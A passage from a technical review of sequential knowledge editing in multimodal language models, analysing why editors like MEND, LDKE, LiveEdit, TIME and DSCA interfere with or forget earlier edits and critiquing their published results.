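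| The same question, no images | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% |
| The same question, different visual features | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 10% |

In the second row, k₁·k₂ is 9 and |k₂|² is 10. The two questions are unrelated, but the layer can barely distinguish them because their images share one strong feature. In the last row, strong visual features help because only they separate two edits with the same wording. Large visual features therefore cause interference only to the extent that different images share them.

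Whether a spill ruins the old edit also depends on how similar the two edits' answers are. If the layer's output is a single number that starts at 0 for both keys in the second row, a first edit that requires +1 also raises the second key's output to 0.9. If the second edit requires −1, it must lower that output by 1.9, and 90% of the change reaches the first key, whose output drops from 1 to −0.71. If the second edit also requires +1, it adds only 0.1, and the first key's output ends at 1.09. This fits the results in *MINED*, where edits that all had the answer "Unknown" survived, while edits with different names as answers overwrote one another.

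Small side effects can add up over a long sequence of edits. If each of 100 later edits moves an old output by 1% of a full correction, always in the same direction, the total is 100%. If the directions are unrelated, the changes partly cancel and the total is typically about 10%. The latest edit avoids this buildup because the editor calculates its correction from the current weights. This would produce the pattern seen with fine-tuning in CulturalBind, where recent edits survived far better than early ones.

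### Do images make inputs more alike?

Some direct evidence comes from *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, which introduced the editor LDKE. The paper compared BLIP-2's internal vector for an edited question with its vectors for other questions, each taken at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average cosine similarity, which is 100% for vectors that point the same way and 0% for perpendicular ones. The last column uses vectors from a small network trained to tell related questions from unrelated ones.

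| Compared with the edited question | Model's own vectors | Trained network's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A rewording, same image | 94.70% | 93.16% |
| A related question, same image | 75.40% | 69.66% |
| An unrelated question, same image | 67.70% | 30.03% |
| An unrelated question, no image | 17.30% | 6.70% |

An unrelated question about the same image is almost as similar to the edit as a related one. For keys of equal length, the share in the formula above equals their cosine similarity, so a plain rank-one edit could carry about two-thirds of its correction to the unrelated question. This estimate is rough because the layer transforms these vectors further before they become keys. Part of the gap between 67.70% and 17.30% may also come from the presence of any image, since the comparison doesn't include an unrelated question about a different image.

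The effect on answers is large even after one edit. The FGVEdit dataset pairs each edit with other questions about the same image. After fine-tuning changed BLIP-2's language model, the model kept 76.93% of its answers to unrelated text questions, but only 35.86% of its answers to unrelated questions about the edited image. With MEND, the figures were 98.43% and 71.59%. The gap was wider on the more recent InternVL3.5, where MEND preserved 96.43% of text answers and 19.83% of answers about the edited image.

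The few unrelated answers that changed under M-ORE also suggest that the image contributes to interference. Their images were more similar to the edited image than were the images for answers that stayed the same. Similar wording is an unlikely cause, because Li and colleagues found that the questions whose answers changed had less word overlap with the edited question (0.031) than those whose answers stayed the same (0.063).

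An edit needs some overlap to work on a reworded question or a new photograph, so removing all overlap would not solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' later study of edit scope, 28.60% of M-ORE's successful edits on LLaVA-1.5 failed to carry over to such variants but did not leak elsewhere, while 7.20% carried over but leaked. An editor has to separate useful overlap from harmful overlap. The trained network's vectors suggest the model has the information to make this distinction, at least for questions about a single image.

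### When visual features dominate the statistics

ROME and AlphaEdit limit an edit's effect on other knowledge by collecting statistics on the keys they should protect. Li and colleagues argue that visual features weaken this protection because they are larger than text features and dominate any statistics that combine the two. They call this problem cross-modal conflict.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose C now records 100 times as much activity along the visual entry as along each text entry, and ROME's full formula corrects (0, 1, 3). The share of the correction that reaches the other image question, (1, 0, 3), falls from 90% to 8%, but the share that reaches a text-only question with the key (0, 1, 0) rises from 10% to 92%. Because the visual statistics are so large, the formula puts nearly all of the correction into the text entry.

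Li and colleagues say that combined statistics bias updates towards visual directions and weaken the preservation of text. The second claim matches this example, but the first seems to conflict with their own formula, which multiplies the gradient by (I + C)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This shrinks the update most in the directions where C is largest, so if visual features dominate C, the formula protects them more than text.

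To measure the imbalance, they compared the projector's output with the language model's hidden states in BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. The visual features had higher variance than the text features in the early language layers, while variance in the other layers differed from layer to layer. In a separate comparison of how strongly each part of the model was active, the projector contributed most. That comparison used only four caption examples.

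The size difference also appears in newer models. In Qwen2-VL, the projector's mean output was 17.67, compared with 4.60 to 11.66 for selected feed-forward layers. In Qwen3-VL, it was 51.51, compared with 10.03 to 25.50. Because the statistics multiply each key by itself, a vector twice as large counts four times as much.

There is fairly good evidence that visual features are large, but weaker evidence that they cause edits to fail. ROME and AlphaEdit use separate statistics for each edited layer, so the relevant question is whether image keys outweigh text keys within that layer. Li and colleagues instead compared the projector with the language layers, and their AlphaEdit runs edited the last seven layers, although the variance gap was clearest in the early ones. High variance also doesn't show that images share features. In the example with (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), the visual entry is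 3 in both, so it has no variance, yet it causes all of the interference.

AlphaEdit's results are consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation but don't confirm it. Its reliability on BLIP-2 captions was 30.77 after one edit and 27.94 after 100, so it was failing before edits could accumulate. Li and colleagues suggest that distorted statistics and difficulty locating multimodal facts are both likely reasons. M-ORE keeps separate statistics for the projector and the language layers, but the two variants in its main ablation change other parts of the method. A version of M-ORE with combined statistics would have tested their explanation more directly.

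### Ten edits that change the same weights

Li and colleagues also examined how the updates themselves overlap. They made ten successive MEND edits to BLIP-2, using captions from E-IC, and compared the weight changes for each pair of edits in two ways:

- **Overlap** takes the weights that each edit changed most and counts how many appear on both lists. If each list has 100 weights and 40 appear on both, the overlap is 40%.
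- **Cosine similarity** treats each update as one long vector and measures whether the two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions.

Overlap and cosine similarity measure different things. Two edits that changed exactly the same weights in opposite directions would have full overlap but a negative cosine similarity.

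Early edits changed varied sets of weights, while later ones kept changing the same small set, which Li and colleagues call an "edit core". Most of the cosine similarities between updates were positive, and the late updates were strongly aligned, so the changes added up rather than cancelling out. Both measures declined only slowly as the distance between two edits grew, and even distant edits remained somewhat related. Li and colleagues conclude that later edits gradually overwrite earlier ones by pushing the same weights further in the same direction.

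For two rank-one updates, e₁k₁ᵀ and e₂k₂ᵀ, the cosine similarity of the updates equals the cosine similarity of the keys multiplied by that of the corrections, which links this measurement to the earlier formula. A high value therefore requires similar keys, which is the condition for interference. It also requires similar corrections, which is odd for captions of different pictures. Shared wording across captions could explain some of this similarity, but not why it grew over the sequence of edits.

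The growth may instead come from MEND itself. On BLIP-2 captions, MEND loses nearly all of its reliability within ten edits, so these measurements cover the period when it breaks down. A failing editor might produce nearly the same update for every edit. The repeated use of the same weights would then be a result of the breakdown as well as a cause of forgetting.

Ten edits are also too few to show much about how the distance between edits affects the similarity of their updates. They form nine neighbouring pairs but only one pair nine edits apart, and every distant pair includes an early edit. If the first five updates were unrelated to all the others and the last five were identical, the average cosine similarity would be 0.44 for neighbours, 0.29 for edits three apart and 0 for edits five or more apart, even though distance had no effect.

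Over ten edits to the same model, M-ORE's overlaps stayed low and its cosine similarities stayed near zero, so repeated edits to BLIP-2 don't have to reuse the same weights heavily. To show that heavy reuse is common, researchers would need to measure it in fine-tuning and other editors, on several backbones and over hundreds of edits. The general principle that overlapping keys cause interference follows from the matrix equation and doesn't depend on this experiment.

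### Why learned update networks fail so early

Ordinary interference leaves the newest edit intact, so an editor that forgot all but its latest edit would still have a reliability of at least 10 after ten edits. MEND scored 3.58 with LLaVA-1.5 on E-VQA at that point, and LDKE was close to zero on VLKEB, so something must also have stopped the new edits from working.

The likely reason is that both editors rely on a network trained on the original model. After the first edit, that network receives gradients from weights it was not trained on.

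A simple example shows how earlier edits can make a later one backfire. Suppose a layer has one weight w, its output is wk, and the error is e = wk − v. For the loss ½e², the gradient is ek. In the original model, k is always 1, so a network can learn to edit w by subtracting exactly the gradient, which removes the whole error. Suppose edits to a lower layer then double k. The gradient becomes 2e, and subtracting it from w changes the output by −4e. The error goes from e to −3e, tripling in size.

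MEND is exposed to this problem because it edits several layers at once. In the LDKE tests on BLIP-2, it edited layers 29 to 31, so a change in layer 29 alters the keys that reach the two layers above it. An excessive correction would change those keys further and make the next correction worse. This feedback could explain why Huang and colleagues' models eventually produced invalid numbers when edited with MEND. Nikandrou and colleagues left MEND out of their sequential tests because its network is trained on the initial weights. They cited earlier evidence from text-only models that its updates become unreliable.

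LDKE shows that targeting edits more carefully does not remove the weakness. For each edit, it measures how much each feed-forward layer in the second half of the model raises the probability of the desired answer, and selects the layers that raise it most. A MEND-style network then generates changes for those layers. LDKE applies the changed weights only when an incoming question's similarity to the edit, measured with the trained vectors described above, is at least 0.5.

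This works well for a single edit, with LDKE's reliability on VLKEB reaching 96.77 on Gemma 3 and 97.78 on InternVL3.5. But LDKE collapsed within ten successive edits. In the same comparison, LiveEdit, which keeps each edit in a separate module, stayed stable through 100, so the edits themselves were evidently manageable. According to the paper, later edits also tend to overwrite earlier ones, but overwriting alone would have left the tenth edit working. A fault in how LDKE chooses between edited and original weights could also have contributed.

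Scores recorded right after each edit would answer the question. Li and colleagues state in their later paper that M-ORE's protocol records them, but as discussed earlier, their published MEND scores probably come from a different calculation.

### How stored edits get mixed up

SERAC, LTE and RECIPE store edits outside the original weights, so a new edit cannot overwrite an old one. These methods can still retrieve the wrong edit, and the risk grows as edits accumulate because each one is another possible match.

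If each of the other stored edits had an independent 0.1% chance of matching a question better than the right edit does, the editor would retrieve the right one 99% of the time from a store of 10 edits, 91% from 100 and only 37% from 1,000. With 1,000 edits, it would fail to retrieve the right edit for most questions, even though the edits themselves had not changed.

Performance declines less abruptly in real stores, as it did for RECIPE on VLKEB, because some questions are much easier to confuse than others. Edits with the same wording but different images are the hardest case, since an editor that matches only the text cannot tell them apart.

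Adding the image to the match helps only if the editor uses the right part of it. A photograph of a footballer also contains grass, a crowd and advertising, and the image for another edit may contain all of these too. In one of Chen and colleagues' ablations, LiveEdit selected edits by the whole image instead of the features relevant to the question. After 1,000 E-VQA edits to BLIP-2, this change lowered reliability only from 94.42 to 93.60, but it lowered image locality from 97.38 to 84.77. Whole-image matching still found most of the right edits, but it also activated edits for unrelated images. MSCKE, which extends SERAC's classifier to use both images and text, also declined over 10 and 100 edits in the LDKE comparison.

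Editors that use experts have a similar problem with routing. *LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) first studied a conventional set of four experts attached to the text-only model LLaMA2-7B, making 1,000 edits in 100 batches of ten. Nearly every batch scored 100 immediately after editing, but the final model scored only about 60 overall, and some of the earliest edits scored close to zero.

Wang and Li recorded which expert handled each input during training and which handled it in the final test. When the model learned all 1,000 edits as one batch, the experts largely matched. After sequential editing, they often differed, so many questions went to experts that had not learned their answers. Later training could also change the experts in this setup, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from routing alone.

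LEMoE freezes old experts and their key vectors to prevent such changes, and uses the same routing calculation in training and testing. But the router's other weights, which convert an input into a vector for comparison with the keys, continue to train. An old question's vector can therefore move closer to a new expert's key even though the question's own expert has not changed. Each new expert also adds another wrong choice the router could make, which is consistent with LEMoE's sharp decline between 10 and 100 edits on LLaVA-1.5.

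The order of the edits matters too. When Wang and Li shuffled the same 1,000 edits, the conventional expert system's results varied by more than 20 points, and with 100 edits they ranged from about 30 to 90. Results were better when similar edits fell in the same batch and different batches had less in common. LEMoE therefore groups similar edits before it begins, but this requires having the edits in advance, and in sequential editing they arrive one after another.

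## Can each edit be kept in a module of its own?

LEMoE freezes its old experts, but its router keeps changing, so it can send an old question to the wrong expert. LiveEdit, from Chen and colleagues, gives every edit its own expert and finishes training the router before the first edit. Each edit then adds one item to a store without changing what is already there. Two newer editors, TIME and DSCA, start from the same idea but share or compress more.

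### How LiveEdit makes an expert

LiveEdit acts only on the output of layer 21 of the language model. To make an edit, it runs the image, the question and the required answer through the frozen model and collects the hidden vectors at that layer. A generator trained in advance turns these vectors into two small matrices, U and V, with four rows each.

The generator uses cross-attention, which lets one set of vectors draw information from another:

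CA(x, y) = softmax(x W₁ (y W₂)ᵀ) y W₃.

Here y holds the edit's hidden vectors, x holds four learned query vectors, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices. Each query assigns a weight to every hidden vector in the edit, and its output is the weighted average of the transformed vectors. One set of queries produces the rows of U and another produces the rows of V.

The resulting expert works like a tiny feed-forward layer:

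expert(h) = ReLU(h Uᵀ) V.

LiveEdit takes the dot product of the hidden vector h with each row of U, sets any negative results to zero, and adds each row of V in proportion to the corresponding result. It needs no gradient steps for a new edit, because its generator produces U and V directly.

MEND also relies on a network trained in advance, and it collapses within ten edits on some tests. LiveEdit avoids the likely cause of that collapse. Its generator takes hidden vectors from layer 21 before any expert has changed them, so it produces the same expert for a given edit whether that edit comes first or thousandth. Later edits cannot overwrite that expert. If an edit works alone but fails in a long sequence, LiveEdit must have selected the wrong experts or blended the right one with others.

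### How it chooses among the experts

LiveEdit stores two feature vectors with each expert, one for the edit's image and one for its question. The image feature depends on the question. A learned vector first draws information from the question through cross-attention, and the result then draws information from the image. If the question is about the colour of someone's clothes, the image feature should therefore capture the clothes and leave out the grass behind them.

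When a new input x arrives, a second feature extractor of the same design produces an image feature a(x) and a question feature q(x). LiveEdit first filters the experts by image. It keeps expert e if

a(x) · aₑ > a(x) · a₀(x),

where aₑ is the stored image feature and a₀(x) is the feature that the extractor draws from a learned stand-in for an image, using the same question. The stand-in serves as a threshold that adapts to each input, so nobody has to choose a cut-off by hand.

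The paper's explanation of this formula contradicts it. Chen and colleagues write that LiveEdit should leave an edit out if the input resembles that edit more than it resembles the stand-in. The formula must be correct, because training pushes a relevant edit above the threshold and an unrelated one below it, so the rule in the text would discard the expert needed to answer the question.

An image can match several edits, since people may ask different things about the same picture. LiveEdit therefore weights the remaining experts by how well their questions match. With sₑ = q(x) · qₑ, scaled down by a constant, the weight of expert e is

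wₑ = σ(sₑ) × exp(sₑ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum covers the experts that passed the filter and σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) lies between 0 and 1. The new hidden vector is

h′ = h + Σₑ wₑ ReLU(h Uₑᵀ) Vₑ.

The fraction in wₑ sets each expert's share, and the shares always add up to 1. If only one expert passed the image filter, its share would be 1 even for a completely unrelated question. Multiplying by σ(sₑ) keeps that expert from being applied at full strength. At a similarity of −5, it cuts the expert's weight to 0.7%.

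An expert that fails the filter adds exactly zero, which separates edits more strongly than a small dot product between their weight updates. But experts that pass can still conflict. Suppose someone edits the answer to a question about a company's chief executive, then edits it again a year later using the same photograph and wording. LiveEdit's stored features come only from the image and question, so both edits have identical features and receive equal weights. The formula doesn't account for an edit's age, so the model would blend the old and new answers unless someone deleted the old expert.

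*Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey of multimodal models built from experts, lists this kind of disagreement as an open problem for the wider field. It also warns that rarely used experts may hold important specialised knowledge, so deleting them would be risky. The risk applies to edits too, since a correction about an obscure object may be needed only once a year.

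### What the training rewards

LiveEdit trains the generator and both feature extractors together, while the vision-language model stays frozen. Each training step uses eight edits, with a related question or image and an unrelated input for each. The edit loss for one of them is

−log P(required answer | edited input) − log P(required answer | related input) + KL(original ‖ edited).

The first two terms reward reliability and generality. The last penalises any difference between the original and edited models' predictions on the unrelated input. During this step the experts for all eight edits are active together, so the generator has to produce experts that still work when mixed with others.

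The routing losses train the features. Most of them use a contrastive loss,

−log [exp(z · z⁺) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ)],

which is small when the vector z is much more similar to its correct match z⁺ than to the other candidates zⱼ. For image features, a related input's correct match is its own edit, and the competitors are the other edits and the stand-in. For an unrelated input, the correct match is the stand-in itself.

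Question features have two losses. One is contrastive and teaches the extractors to rank the right edit above the rest. The other,

−log σ(s for the right edit) − log(1 − σ(s for another question)),

teaches them to give a low similarity when nothing matches. Chen and colleagues add all the losses with equal weight. They argue that the image-filter loss shares no parameters with the others, and that choosing the right expert also helps the edit loss, so the goals don't compete.

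This training may inflate LiveEdit's locality scores. In E-VQA and E-IC, the unrelated image questions come from OK-VQA in both the training and test sets, so LiveEdit could learn to recognise OK-VQA's style of question and stay inactive for it, without becoming equally good at ignoring other unrelated questions. Unrelated questions from an independent source would be a harder test.

### One question and three stored edits

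Chen and colleagues give an example in which LiveEdit needs both the image filter and the question weights. The question is "What is the color of the metal object in the picture?", and the table lists the three stored edits whose images match best. The third column gives the weights LiveEdit would assign if all three passed the filter. The last column gives the weights after the filter removes the third edit, calculated from the published weights on the assumption that the store contains only these three edits.

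| Stored edit | Image filter | Weight without the filter | Weight with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metal object is used to extinguish fires | Passes | 0.047 | 0.09 |
| The equipment in the picture is colored red | Passes | 0.398 | 0.79 |
| The color of the metal object in the picture is silver | Fails | 0.466 | 0 |

The third edit has almost the same wording as the question, so it gets the largest weight when only text is compared. The filter removes it because it has the wrong picture. The first edit has the best-matching picture, but it is about what the object is for, so its question has low similarity to the one being asked. An editor that chose by image match alone would pick the first edit and fail.

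The second edit ends up with most of the weight, 0.79, so the model should answer "red", though the fire-extinguishing expert still contributes a little. Under the weight formula, the published weights correspond to similarities of about 0.69, 2.50 and 2.65. With the third edit gone, the second one's share is exp(2.50) / (exp(0.69) + exp(2.50)) = 0.86, and multiplying by σ(2.50) = 0.92 gives 0.79.

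Most questions may be easier than this. Chen and colleagues give two other examples, from a store of 100 edits, in which the right expert received a weight of about 0.9. The next two experts would each have received less than one ten-billionth even without the image filter. In one example, the wording alone separated the edits, because the question asked for the colour of an athlete's clothes while the competing edits named the sport and described the man heading the ball.

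### What remains after 1,000 edits

The table gives LiveEdit's results on LLaVA-1.5.

| Dataset and measure | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-VQA, reliability | 94.28 | 93.79 | 93.54 | 92.93 |
| E-VQA, image generality | 88.01 | 86.42 | 85.89 | 84.30 |
| E-VQA, image locality | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.31 | 96.43 |
| VLKEB, reliability | 96.43 | 95.54 | 94.56 | 92.22 |
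| VLKEB, text generality | 95.22 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.97 |
| VLKEB, image generality | 93.72 | 91.25 | 89.56 | 82.75 |
| E-IC, reliability | 82.16 | 81.93 | 80.81 | 72.80 |
| E-IC, image generality | 78.27 | 75.55 | 63.52 | 57.05 |

LiveEdit's advantage over the general editors is largest on VLKEB. After 1,000 edits, its reliability there is 24 points higher than that of the next best, FT-L, whereas on E-VQA it leads RECIPE by only 6 points. Chen and colleagues designed the image filter for edits like VLKEB's, which have similar questions but different images, so the size of the gap is good evidence that the filter helps.

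Results are weaker for new wordings and new pictures. On VLKEB, both kinds of generality fall by 11 points over the sequence, while reliability falls by 4. On E-VQA, LiveEdit's image generality after 1,000 edits is barely above RECIPE's 83.09. A different photograph of the same thing has to resemble the stored image feature closely enough for the edit's expert to pass the filter, and that expert then has to outweigh all the others that pass.

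Captions are harder still. After a single caption edit, LiveEdit scores 82.16, below MEND, SERAC, LTE, RECIPE and LEMoE. No other edit could have interfered, so the expert itself must be falling short. This result fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that captions carry more information than short answers.

The later decline has a different cause. Caption requests are worded so similarly that every expert whose image passes the filter gets a share of the weight. If five experts passed with equal similarities, the right one would get at most a fifth of the strength it has alone.

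RECIPE and SERAC level off at a reliability of about 53 on these captions. If that is also LiveEdit's baseline, LiveEdit keeps about 68% of its improvement in reliability after 1,000 edits. With a baseline of about 49 for new images, it keeps only 27% of its improvement on them. On BLIP-2 and E-VQA, where the unedited scores are known, it keeps 97% of its improvement in reliability and 88% of its improvement on new images.

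LiveEdit's text locality is 100.00 at every length on LLaVA-1.5, but this is probably guaranteed in the same way as FT-M's. A question without an image has no image feature to compare with the stored ones, so no expert can pass the filter. For the same reason, an edit would not help with a text-only question. Someone who corrected a footballer's club through a photograph might still get the old club when asking about him by name.

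### Which parts of LiveEdit matter

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the routing and repeated the test with 1,000 E-VQA edits on BLIP-2.

| Version | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LiveEdit | 94.42 | 91.98 | 84.65 | 97.38 |
| Plain average of the experts that pass the filter | 88.92 | 81.49 | 70.94 | 75.66 |
| No training to reject unrelated questions | 87.93 | 83.77 | 73.40 | 76.93 |
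| No training to rank the right question first | 89.21 | 85.46 | 77.34 | 91.69 |

A plain average weights all remaining experts equally and always applies their combined correction at full strength. Image locality falls by 22 points because any unrelated question whose image passes the filter now gets that full correction. Removing only the training to reject unrelated questions lowers locality by nearly as much. Most of the protection therefore comes from teaching the model when to apply no edit, and choosing between edits matters less for locality.

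Reliability falls by only 5 to 6 points in all three runs, so for most edited questions, either the filter alone must leave few competitors or the right expert must be strong enough to work at reduced weight. No test uses question weighting without the image filter. The closest is the whole-image run described earlier, so the filter's full contribution remains unmeasured.

The experts can be smaller than the ones LiveEdit uses. The average of the five measures was 92.06 with one row in U and V, 92.95 with two, 93.69 with the standard four and 93.81 with eight. Performance also depended on the layer where LiveEdit adds its correction, improving with depth up to layer 21 and then declining slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier layers have not yet processed the question well enough for the feature extractors, and that by later layers the answer is largely determined.

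### TIME: experts that do their own routing

LiveEdit stores a complete expert and two routing features for every edit, about 160 KB in all on LLaVA-1.5. *TIME*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, stores each edit more compactly and drops the separate router. The editor represents an edit as a tensor, an array of numbers that can have more than two dimensions, and stores it in factorized form. The factorization, called CP decomposition, writes the array as a sum of products of vectors. For three dimensions,

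T[i, j, k] = Σᵣ aᵣ[i] bᵣ[j] cᵣ[k].

The saving comes from the short vectors. Take a matrix that maps 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs. Even a rank-one version requires two vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 in total. But we can also arrange the matrix as a 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 array, with two dimensions for the input and two for the output. One term of the decomposition then needs four vectors of 64 numbers, or 256 in total. (These sizes illustrate the principle and are not TIME's own settings.)

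Some of those vectors describe the input side, and TIME also uses them for routing. In the simplest case, an expert with input direction u and output direction v adds (h · u) v to the hidden vector h. If h has no component along u, the expert adds nothing. Because u also determines which inputs the correction applies to, a new edit needs no separate retrieval feature.

LiveEdit's matrix U already has some of this effect, since an expert outputs nothing if every dot product is zero or negative. But LiveEdit doesn't depend on it, because the router has already removed most of the wrong experts. An expert that does its own routing has no earlier filter, so if u includes a strong feature that another edit's image shares, the expert will also change the output for that image.

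Compression could make this harder to avoid. In the example above, the two input vectors of 64 numbers each combine into a direction with 4,096 entries, so only 128 numbers determine that direction. Most directions in the full space cannot be formed this way, including some that might separate two similar photographs. Adding more terms to the decomposition would allow more directions but reduce the saving.

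*TIME* reports the best results to date on lifelong editing benchmarks, with lower memory use and faster inference. If those results hold, separate routers are less necessary than LiveEdit's design implies. The most informative test would compare the same compressed experts with and without a separate router, on edits with similar questions and images.

### DSCA: one module for each concept

The third editor, DSCA, which Das and Jena presented at CVPR 2026, groups edits by concept. For example, all edits about cars might share one module, and all edits about bicycles another. The modules change the vector h that combines information from the image and the text.

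DSCA discovers the concepts as data arrive. It keeps a running average, or prototype, of the vectors in each group and assigns a new vector to the group with the nearest prototype. If the vector's distance from that prototype exceeds the group's mean distance by more than a set number of standard deviations, the vector starts a new group instead.

Each group gets a subspace, a limited set of directions in which its module can change h. DSCA finds these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out those along which the group's vectors vary most. Before running PCA on a later concept's vectors, it removes the parts that lie in earlier concepts' subspaces. This keeps the subspaces nearly orthogonal, so a change to h within one has almost no component in another.

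For concept k, let the 128 rows of Rₖ be the directions of its subspace. The module proposes the change

Δₖ = Γₖ(h) Rₖᵀ [(Wₖh + bₖ) − Rₖh].

Rₖh gives the input's current coordinates in the subspace, and Wₖh + bₖ gives the coordinates it should have after the edit. If these are (2, 0) and (0.5, 1) in a two-dimensional subspace, subtracting the first from the second gives (−1.5, 1). Multiplying this difference by Rₖᵀ produces a vector the same size as h. The gate Γₖ(h) then multiplies each entry of that vector by a number between 0 and 1.

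Several modules may act on one input:

h′ = h + Σₖ wₖ Δₖ.

To choose which modules to activate, DSCA first keeps the concepts whose image prototypes are similar enough to the input's image. It then compares h with those concepts' combined image-and-text prototypes and converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1. At the paper's settings, three concepts with cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 would get weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. On average, about three modules are active per input.

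Das and Jena compare their results with the figures Chen and colleagues published for LiveEdit. All the scores below are for LLaVA-1.5.

| Measure | DSCA, E-VQA, 1 edit | DSCA, E-VQA, 1,000 edits | LiveEdit, E-VQA, 1,000 edits | DSCA, VLKEB, 1,000 edits | LiveEdit, VLKEB, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.12 | 96.85 | 92.93 | 98.10 | 92.22 |
| Text generality | 97.30 | 93.10 | 90.16 | 93.80 | 83.97 |
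| Image generality | 97.25 | 88.00 | 84.30 | 89.70 | 82.75 |
| Text locality | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Image locality | 99.83 | 98.20 | 96.43 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

DSCA scores higher than LiveEdit wherever LiveEdit has room to improve, and the gap is largest for text generality on VLKEB. DSCA is again weakest when the image is new. On E-VQA, its image generality falls by 9 points between 1 and 1,000 edits, while its reliability falls by little more than 1. The long test leaves out captions, which are hardest for LiveEdit, and the scores being compared come from separate experiments by two teams.

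### Are DSCA's edits isolated by construction?

Das and Jena claim that their design isolates edits "by construction" and so eliminates interference between concepts. To support this, they prove that if two subspaces are exactly orthogonal, a change within one doesn't alter the input's coordinates in the other. For subspaces that overlap slightly, they show that the interference is at most the combined size of the updates multiplied by √ε, where ε is the largest overlap between any two subspaces.

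They measured a mean overlap of about 0.003 through 1,000 edits, compared with more than 0.1 when they didn't keep the subspaces apart. Using 0.003 for ε would limit interference to about 5% of the combined updates. But in the proof, ε must be the largest overlap, which can be much higher than the mean. If one pair in a hundred had an overlap of 0.3 and the others had none, the mean would still be 0.003, but the limit would rise to 55%.

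The gate creates a more basic problem for the proof, which assumes that the gated change stays in the concept's subspace. Multiplying the entries of a vector by different amounts usually changes its direction. Suppose one subspace contains the direction (1, 1) and another contains (1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. A module in the first subspace proposes the change (1, 1), and its gate keeps the first entry and removes the second. The result is (1, 0), which equals half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The gated change therefore has a component in the second subspace that is half as long as the original change, even though the overlap between the subspaces is zero.

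Even without the gate, orthogonality would not guarantee the right answer, because later layers take the whole hidden vector as input, with all its subspaces. If DSCA activates the "bicycle" module for a question about a car, the added bicycle component can change the answer even if the car coordinates stay the same. The router is meant to prevent this, but Das and Jena acknowledge that overlapping or ambiguous concepts can lead to wrong assignments and leftover interference.

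Once any concept passes DSCA's image filter, the routing weights add up to 1, even if none of the concepts matches well. LiveEdit can instead shrink the total towards zero, and its ablation shows how much that helps. DSCA has only its gate to limit the effect of a poor match.

Its training includes a penalty intended to keep modules inactive on unrelated inputs, but it is unclear from the published description how that penalty could work. The penalty applies to routing scores, which depend on the frozen model's vectors and on the prototypes, and gradient training changes neither. Yet removing the penalty increased the reported loss of locality from 0.5 to 2.1 points, so the code presumably does something the description omits.

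### Many edits in one module

Orthogonal subspaces also don't separate edits within the same concept, and many edits must share a concept. LLaVA-1.5's hidden vectors have 4,096 entries. If DSCA's combined vector is the same size, it has room for only 32 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 128 directions each. A 33rd would raise the mean overlap to at least 0.125, far above the 0.003 that Das and Jena measured. With at most 32 modules, a thousand edits would average at least 31 per module.

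Those edits share Wₖ, bₖ and the gate, all of which DSCA trains by gradient descent. A later edit about one car can therefore overwrite an earlier edit about another, just as in ordinary fine-tuning. DSCA confines this risk to a smaller group of edits.

Training on other examples may keep this under control. Each step combines a batch of edits with a batch of unrelated inputs, called replay samples. For the replay samples, a contrastive loss keeps the edited vector closer to its own original version than to the originals of other samples. This protects unrelated answers through training, which is the kind of "soft" constraint Das and Jena set out to replace with structure. The published algorithm also draws its edit batches from the stream of edits and doesn't limit them to the newest edit. If earlier edits stay in that stream, DSCA has the advantage of rehearsing them, which LiveEdit doesn't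 need.

A concept's module becomes active only after its group has collected 32 samples, so the first edit in a new group should have no effect. Das and Jena nevertheless report 98.12% reliability after one edit, probably because the modules in that test had already formed from other data. Preparing an editor this way would be reasonable, but it is unclear what happens when a correction concerns something unlike anything in the preparation data.

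Orthogonality seems to help in the ablations, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of protection. Removing it lowered edit success from 98.0 to 95.8 and increased the loss of locality from 0.5 to 2.8 points, so most of the locality survived. The full version of DSCA scored about the same in this test as it did on single edits, so the ablation may not cover a long sequence, where interference would have more time to build up. None of the ablations removes the replay samples.

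Das and Jena tested forgetting directly on CoIN, a benchmark in which a model learns a series of whole tasks. They used a different model, PaliGemma-3B, and compared DSCA with PAM, which merges what it learns from each task into the model. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the model learned them to the end of the series.

| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
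|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.29 | 43.36 | −39.51 |
| PAM | 76.31 | 49.89 | −19.45 |
| DSCA | 76.48 | 49.96 | −9.37 |

By the paper's definitions of these three columns, final accuracy minus accuracy just after each task must equal backward transfer multiplied by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of tasks, because no training follows the last task to cause forgetting. The fine-tuning figures fit this equation exactly if T is 6. DSCA's figures don't fit it for any T, since its accuracy falls by 26.5 points while its backward transfer implies a fall of at most 9.4.

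PAM's figures, which Das and Jena took from its paper, have a similar mismatch. This may be because PAM measures accuracy on a new task before merging it into the model, so that its columns measure different things. Whatever the reason for DSCA's mismatch, its two accuracy figures would imply a backward transfer of about −32 over six tasks, almost the same as PAM's would. The claim that DSCA forgets half as much as PAM therefore depends on the backward transfer column alone, which the accuracy columns contradict. Das and Jena's plot linking forgetting to subspace overlap, with a correlation of about 0.94, also uses backward transfer.

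## Can edits be kept in an outside memory and still be combined?

Keeping every edit separate protects old edits, but some questions depend on two edits at once. Suppose a model identifies the man in a photograph as Boris Johnson, and an edit changes that to Donald Trump. A later edit changes the model's description of Trump from the 45th president to the 47th. If someone then shows the model the photograph and asks what position this person recently took up, answering requires the name from the first edit and the new fact from the second.

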